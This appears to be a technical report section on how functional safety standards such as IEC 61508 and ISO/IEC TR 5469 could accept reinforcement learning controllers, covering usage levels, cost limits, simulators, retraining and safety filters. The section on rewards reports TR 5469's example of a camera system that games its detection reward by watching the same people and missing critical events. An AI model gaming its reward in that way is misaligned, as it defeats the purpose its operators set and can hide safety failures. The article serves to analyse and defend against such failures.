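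Industry is probably adopting reinforcement learning faster than the research literature suggests for tasks like the one in Yokkaichi, where a learned controller improves efficiency and conventional equipment provides the protection. There is much less sign of a move towards learned policies that perform safety functions themselves. ENEOS's operators next want to use the technology in a downstream polymerisation plant, which they expect to be difficult, but the company still advises other manufacturers never to depend on AI alone.

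## What the standards accept, and what they would need to add

IEC 61508 has no established route for accepting a trained policy as a safety function. A third edition is close to publication, but its draft refers developers of such policies to a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which was still in preparation in 2026. Putting the policy under a conventional safety function is much easier. Before assessors could accept a constraint as evidence, standards committees would have to settle how developers should derive its limit, how much testing must support it, and what happens when developers retrain the policy.

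### One entry from 2010

IEC 61508 grades software techniques separately for each SIL. According to Lundteigen's course notes on the standard, developers who leave out a "highly recommended" technique have to explain why, and they are strongly advised against using a "not recommended" technique but may still do so with a justification.

In the 2010 edition, the table of software architecture techniques lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction". Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from about 2018 by one of the chip maker's engineers, summarises the guidance as "not recommended" above SIL 1 and neutral at SIL 1. The post also quotes a more favourable passage from Part 7 of the standard, which describes AI as an efficient way to support supervisory actions in diverse channels (separate parts of a system that do the same job by different methods).

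Taken literally, the entry covers software that corrects faults, not a policy that moves a robot arm. Experts have nevertheless treated it as advice about AI in general. Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues (2024), in *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems*, report an interpretation that advises against AI even for diagnostics. Lundteigen concludes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI at all, which is stricter than the grade itself, since the grade allows exceptions.

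Lundteigen's reasons are stronger than the entry on AI because they would still apply if the entry were deleted. They concern the standard's expectations that safety software be correctly specified, free from design faults, simple, and predictable. Each of these is hard for a trained policy to meet.

### The third edition

The third edition of IEC 61508 has reached its final votes. Voting on Part 1, which contains the general requirements, closed on 13 November 2026, as did voting on Parts 5 and 7. IEC's catalogue entry for Part 1 doesn't give the result. Part 3, on software, matters most for a reinforcement learning policy. National committees voted on an earlier draft of it between February and May 2025, and IEC registered the final text for approval on 1 June 2026. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027, and the 2010 edition applies until then.

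The draft replaces the old remark with three "software technology classes". They correspond to a scheme in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually known as TR 5469:

- **Class I:** developers can build and review the software using existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards don't fully cover the software, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that make it safe enough.
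- **Class III:** existing standards don't cover the software, and nobody knows a set of methods that would make up the difference.

The 2025 draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1* covers Class I software, and covers Class II only in combination with the additional requirements in TS 22440. It does not include Class III.

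Two notes in the draft scope affect what manufacturers can claim. The first allows engineers to apply the SIL concept to the hardware that runs software of any class. A manufacturer could therefore sell a processor as suitable for SIL 2 even if the network running on it belongs to Class III. A buyer shouldn't assume that the rating covers the network.

According to the second note, the standard gives no final SIL for part of a safety function. A policy without its sensors and brakes is only part of one. The SIL 2 that Abbas and colleagues assigned to two robot policies would therefore be invalid under this draft, even if their arithmetic had been right.

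A joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing TS 22440 in three parts. Part 1 contains requirements for use alongside functional safety standards, according to DIN's German project entry, *Artificial intelligence*. Part 2 provides guidance, and Part 3 gives examples. ISO/IEC's scope for Part 3 covers all AI technologies, with specific details on machine learning. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026.

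The two timetables matter because each document is incomplete without the other. If the third edition appears before Part 1 of TS 22440, developers of Class II software will have a standard that refers to requirements they can't yet obtain.

### Usage levels in TR 5469

The class describes the software, but the risk also depends on what the software does, so TR 5469 adds a second scale. The full scale appears in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical Indian edition of TR 5469.

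| Usage level | Role of the AI | Learning during use |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, with automated decisions | No |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automated decisions, such as diagnostics | No |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | No |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function without automated decisions | No |
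| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | No |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | Possible |

In the scheme that TR 5469 gives as an example, existing standards are sufficient for all three classes at Level D, but only for Class I at every other level. At those levels, Class II needs an "appropriate set of requirements", and according to TR 5469, none is known for Class III. TR 5469 is a technical report with no binding requirements, so a developer can't comply with it as they would with IEC 61508.

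One controller can contain components from different classes. The software libraries that multiply a network's weights may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III. It is Class II if developers can find methods that establish the required properties, and Class III if they cannot. A collision-avoidance network with five inputs, for which verifiers can prove ten properties, is easier to justify as Class II than a policy that steers from camera images.

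Reinforcement learning can also lead to Class I software, because TR 5469 allows engineers to analyse what a model has learned, validate it, and write it into conventional software. For example, a policy might learn that an arm should slow down earlier when it carries a long part. An engineer could confirm this from the arm's braking distance and program it as an ordinary rule. This works for a few rules, but probably not for a whole policy. Even decision trees, which people usually consider explainable, quickly become too complex to understand in real applications, according to TR 5469.

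### Three designs in this scheme

Suppose a policy sorts parts while a conventional safety function stops the arm whenever a person comes too close. TR 5469's example of Level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. The policy would fit this description if it swung the arm towards people more often than the old controller did, even though it looks like Level D because it has no part in the stop.

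At Level D, the developers can use existing standards and treat the policy as ordinary control equipment, so they don't need TS 22440. At Level C, a Class II policy needs the additional requirements in TS 22440, and a Class III policy has no accepted route to compliance. Engineers might argue for Level D by designing the stop function for the highest demand rate the policy could cause. This seems reasonable, but TR 5469 doesn't make clear whether it counts as sufficient control of the policy's behaviour.

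In the second design, the policy itself keeps the arm slow near people, which puts it at Level A1, the most demanding case. The weights must stay frozen during use, and the developers must meet all the additional requirements for Class II. A learned safety filter would also be at Level A1, because it decides which commands reach the motors. A hand-written filter that limits the arm's speed is conventional software.

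The third design keeps learning after installation. The table allows this only at Level D because, as TR 5469 explains, the behaviour moves away from what engineers tested. Another passage merely advises careful consideration before using such systems at Levels A to C, but the table is more specific, and a cautious assessor would follow it. A policy that keeps learning may also change how often it triggers the safety function. That would put it at Level C, where learning during use is not allowed. This design therefore needs particularly strong segregation, such as a fence that nobody can pass while the arm has power.

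### Cars, aircraft and machinery

Car makers have a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in late 2024 as a "publicly available specification" (PAS), a provisional type of document. *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (Embedded Computing Design, 2026), an article by an automotive safety architect, describes three things it adds to ISO 26262. Developers must define the operating domain and show that the vehicle enforces it during use. They must manage the quality and origin of training data. In addition to evidence that they designed the system correctly, they need evidence that it behaves safely across a representative range of real conditions.

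The first and third additions fit a learned driving policy well. The second fits less well, because an assessor would have to examine both stored records and the simulator that produces the agent's data. The document is still changing, and a February 2026 list of new work from ISO (2026) includes a proposal for a separate part on definitions and concepts.

Klüver and colleagues report that in 2024 EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, was considering its own classification of machine learning applications into three levels. The levels would sort applications by type, but would not by themselves give an assessor a way to judge a cost limit or a reward.

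The EU Machinery Regulation applies to factory equipment from January 2027. Klüver and colleagues note that it explicitly counts software that performs a safety function as a safety component. A policy in the second design would therefore itself be a safety component. As adopted in 2023, the regulation also requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. This requirement clearly covers a policy that keeps learning, but it is less obvious whether a policy with frozen weights has "self-evolving" behaviour.

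De Koning and Ghabcheloo (2023) found that EU machinery rules fit learned controllers badly. Their paper, *Machine safety conformance limitations for highly automated and autonomous heavy-duty mobile machinery*, lists six obstacles to showing that such machines conform to the rules, including intended behaviour that comes from data and the limited reach of formal verification.

In the United States, ANSI's *Functional Safety Of Artificial Intelligence For Machinery Applications* (2020) gives guidance on applying functional safety principles to AI. It is also meant to help safety engineers communicate with data scientists who know little about machine hazards.

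The lack of a suitable standard doesn't always rule out a technology. IET says that British developers normally demonstrate safety through standards and recognised codes of practice, but can argue from first principles where none exist. It recommends a precautionary approach when the consequences could be severe and the uncertainty is large. Without a standard, the developers of a learned safety function would have to build the whole argument themselves, and the assessor would have little to compare it with.

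### Turning a requirement into a cost and a limit

TR 5469 describes a general approach to deriving acceptance criteria. Developers start with desirable properties, connect them to topics and then to detailed methods, and derive the criteria from those methods. They defend the result in an overall argument, such as an assurance case. The approach allows a cost limit but doesn't give a rule for calculating one. Shahbeigi and Hawkins found a similar lack of detail in AMLAS and its companion process.

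A useful rule would require developers to state, before training, which event has a cost and whether the limit applies to every step, every mission or an average. If the training algorithm discounts later costs, they would also explain how the discounted limit relates to the original requirement. They would also state whether the policy receives the information it needs to obey the limit. Someone outside the development team would then compare the formula with the written requirement.

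Such a check could have caught the averaged test, the missing step count and the swapped status codes in Imrie and colleagues' work before their delivery vehicle ran.

The rule would also have to cover substitutes for harm, such as a limit on close approaches. Suppose the risk assessment allows 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, and one close approach in 10,000 injures somebody. The limit on close approaches is then

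10⁻⁶ / (1/10,000) = 0.01 per hour

or one in 100 hours. Testers can check this limit with about 300 hours of operation without a close approach. But somebody also has to support the figure of one in 10,000. At 95% confidence, that takes about 30,000 close approaches without an injury. If they occur once in 100 hours, collecting them takes 3 million hours, the same as testing for injuries directly.

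The substitute therefore saves testing time only if engineers can produce close approaches on purpose, perhaps with a dummy in place of the worker. They would have to show that the staged approaches resemble real ones. A standard that accepted the limit of 0.01 without evidence for the conversion would leave the hardest part of the claim unsupported.

The conventional objection is that a cost limit cannot express software integrity, because IEC 61508 assigns no probability to systematic failures. TR 5469 leaves more room for statistics. It describes extending assumptions about random hardware failures to an AI system's surroundings as relatively novel but relevant. The two positions are compatible if a standard treats the cost limit as one requirement among several.

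### Rewards, simulators and exploration

TR 5469 discusses reward hacking using the example of a camera system that earns rewards for detecting people. The system may learn to keep its sensors on the same people and miss critical events elsewhere. The report suggests either having an independent system check the rewards that the main system claims and learn to counter its reward hacking, or training a reward function in advance from the desired outcome alone.

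Both suggestions can introduce another learned component, which needs its own assurance argument. A simpler requirement would be to include the reward in the hazard analysis, as Qi and colleagues did with DeepSTPA. Analysts could ask which unsafe behaviour would earn a high reward and add tests for it, and the assessor would have a document to review.

The report has much more detailed text on simulators. It gives four criteria for judging a set of virtual testing tools:

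- **Fitness for purpose:** the tools suit the test and the operating domain. A simulator for a machine that never works at night doesn't need a validated model of its sensors in low light.
- **Capability:** the tests can reveal the relevant faults, and the developers have justified how far results may differ from reality.
- **Correctness:** the software properly implements the mathematical models.
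- **Accuracy:** the results reproduce measurements from the real world.

Abbas and colleagues' robot simulator would have failed the last test, because it greatly underestimated speed violations. TR 5469 also recommends physical tests to find effects that are hard to simulate, such as hardware delays in feedback loops. The slow start of the InnoCube satellite's wheels was one such effect.

A binding version may come partly from existing rules on software tools. The 2025 draft of Part 3 of IEC 61508 contains a mandatory annex on confidence in offline support tools, which covers planning, classification by use, and user documentation. The annex could plausibly apply to a training simulator, since the simulator's errors can end up in the policy. But the committees may need to write separate criteria for simulators, because a simulator error can change what the policy learns to do, while a compiler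 error usually changes how a program carries out its specification.

Standardising the simulator itself would be harder. TR 5469 observes that developers usually explain their choice of tools and submit it for review during certification. A uniform simulator would make results easier to compare, but it would suit few workplaces. Developers could also tune their policies to its quirks, as they can with any fixed test.

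TR 5469 also warns against random exploration by a system that is still connected to a dangerous process. The simplest rule would forbid this and require training in simulation. It would also have prohibited the trial in two commercial buildings, where the controller learned from its own decisions within fixed limits. A better rule might allow exploration on real equipment if an independent safety function can handle every action the agent can take.

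### Metrics and amounts of testing

Machine learning developers often judge a model by a single figure, such as accuracy or total reward. TR 5469 warns that this can obscure safety problems. It ties confidence in a metric to the number of test cases and says testers should derive that number from the risk reduction they need, but it doesn't set a number for each SIL. Statisticians have already worked out these numbers for failures on demand and failures per hour, so the main decisions are whether to adopt them and which kinds of simulated experience may count toward them.

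Klüver and colleagues propose another method, AI-SIL, which sets a "level of rigour" for development based on the required SIL, the complexity of the inputs and the unpredictability of the outputs. A policy that uses six joint angles would presumably need less work than one that uses camera images. This is a sensible way to plan an assessment, but more rigour doesn't establish a failure rate.

Klüver and colleagues' tool is a small neural network that compares a developer's answers with a list of requirements and reports which SIL the system could achieve. Experts chose how fully the requirements must be met for each level. The tool may make assessments quicker and more consistent, but it can't show that the experts chose the right values, so a standard shouldn't accept its output as evidence about a particular controller.

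TR 5469 raises a more basic difficulty for reinforcement learning. Engineers may be unable to build a reliable "test oracle", a means of determining whether a test passed. It suggests comparing the controller with a well-tested alternative, or redesigning the system so that the learned part moves to Level C.

This is a serious problem for judging individual actions, since nobody may know the best one, but less so for constraints on harm. A simulator can record whether the arm hit a person even if nobody knows the best movement at each step. The definition of harm then limits how good the oracle can be.

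Comparing a learned controller with another controller can't show which one is wrong when they disagree. Companies use reinforcement learning to get behaviour that differs from conventional control, as ENEOS did in Yokkaichi, so a difference isn't necessarily a fault. Engineers would have to investigate each case.

The report also suggests including rare, high-impact events in the test data in proportion to their risk rather than their probability. This makes tests more informative, but the share of tests that fail no longer estimates the failure rate in operation. A standard would have to require developers to report the failures they found and the weights needed to convert them into that rate.

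Some developers will prefer to rely on field experience. The new Part 7 revises the annex on equipment that is "proven in use". There is no agreed threshold, but Lundteigen's notes cite a suggestion from Exida, a certification company, that failure rates be based on 30 million hours across at least ten applications. The column in Yokkaichi has run for about 35,000 hours, roughly a thousandth of that, in a single application. Retraining also matters because it changes the controller, and Exida's figure is for devices that stay the same from one installation to the next.

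### Conditions for retraining

Conventional safety engineering already has strict rules for modifications. Lundteigen explains that even changing a set point, or replacing a pressure transmitter with one that has a different range, may require engineers to revisit the hazard and risk assessment. Retraining a whole network should probably be regulated at least as strictly.

TR 5469 contrasts this with conventional programs, in which engineers usually design protective measures so that they don't interfere with each other and can test each one separately. Engineers can't isolate or separately test the effect of training data added to address one risk.

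The report recommends planning for updates from the earliest stages of design and repeating validation after each development cycle. It also mentions the need to know when an update is safe to install and to detect failed updates. These principles are useful, but an assessor can't use them to determine which evidence is still valid after an update. A standard could require developers to run the full set of simulated tests on every new version and restart the count of operating hours. They would have to justify carrying over any earlier hours.

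Critics of such a rule can reply that freezing the policy is dangerous too. In TR 5469's example, a model judges how close an operator may safely stand to a machine. If somebody increases the machine's speed, the old distance may no longer be enough, even though the model and its inputs look the same.

Strict retraining rules could encourage companies to keep using an outdated policy because a new one costs too much to assess. A separate safety function reduces this incentive, as long as the new policy doesn't raise the demand rate beyond what that function can handle.

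### Credit for run-time filters

Filters are the proposal closest to existing practice. TR 5469 describes a "supervision function" that keeps an AI system within predefined limits, and mentions control barrier functions as one method. It also covers monitors that switch to a conventional backup.

The decomposition that Klüver and colleagues describe assigns the safety requirements more explicitly. A deterministic monitor without AI takes over the learned component's requirements along with its own, and engineers can assess the monitor under existing standards.

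A new rule would still have to address how often the filter acts. A SIL 2 function that acts less than once a year may fail on up to one demand in 100. Now suppose that a policy relies on its filter for ten corrections an hour, and that missing any of them would be dangerous. The hourly limit for SIL 2 then allows at most

10⁻⁶ / 10 = 10⁻⁷ failures per correction

or one in 10 million. A developer who used the on-demand limit for such a filter would overstate its permitted failure probability by a factor of 100,000. Standards should therefore require developers to measure interventions with the final policy and repeat the measurement after retraining, because Hamilton and colleagues found that some agents come to depend on their filters.

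TR 5469 also warns that simple limits can restrict a learned component so much that it merely imitates the limiter, leaving no reason to use it. This is mainly a commercial problem, but it becomes a safety problem if operators respond by relaxing the limits without repeating the analysis that produced them.

The conservative rule is to give the policy no credit and require the filter to meet the whole target. Engineers then don't have to prove anything about the policy's reliability, although they still need an upper bound on how often the filter will have to act. If the policy avoids 99% of dangerous situations before the filter has to act, developers might want to give it partial credit and specify a filter with a lower SIL. But that would make the policy part of the protection, and a fault in a shared sensor could cause both to fail.

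### Should a learned part ever hold a safety function?

The strictest view is that learned safety functions shouldn't exist, so committees shouldn't write rules for them. ENEOS's advice never to depend on AI alone is close to this view. To explain the traditional preference for simplicity, the Analog Devices post cites the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare's remark that designers can make software so simple that it obviously has no deficiencies, or so complicated that it has no obvious ones. A large neural network can at best be in the second group.

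The preference makes practical sense for many machines that reinforcement learning might control, because simple conventional equipment can bring them to a safe state. A learned stop function would have to offer a considerable benefit to justify the extra evidence it needs. Developers can improve efficiency without one by putting the learning in the ordinary controller.

The strongest exceptions are functions that engineers can't easily specify. TR 5469 gives the example of detecting every pedestrian on a road. A requirement for this has to include people in wheelchairs and many other cases that a list might omit, which is why developers use machine learning. This supports using learned perception, but it supports using a learned policy only when choosing the safe action is also too complex for conventional software, as it might be when a damaged drone flying over a crowd has to choose where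 to land.

Klüver and colleagues take an intermediate position. They note that traditional requirements don't permit AI algorithms in safety circuits, but suggest that the algorithms could still reduce dangerous errors by adding diversity. Two copies of a conventional program share its design mistakes, so a learned monitor might detect a problem that both miss. The 2010 edition's passage on diverse channels lends this idea some support.

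TR 5469 already covers this kind of addition. Level C includes AI that clearly reduces risk further and whose failure isn't critical to keeping the risk acceptable. A learned monitor could therefore be allowed to stop the arm but not to restart it or override the conventional stop. False alarms would interrupt production, and they could cause harm on a machine that can't stop safely, so the monitor's developers would have to include unnecessary stops in the hazard analysis.
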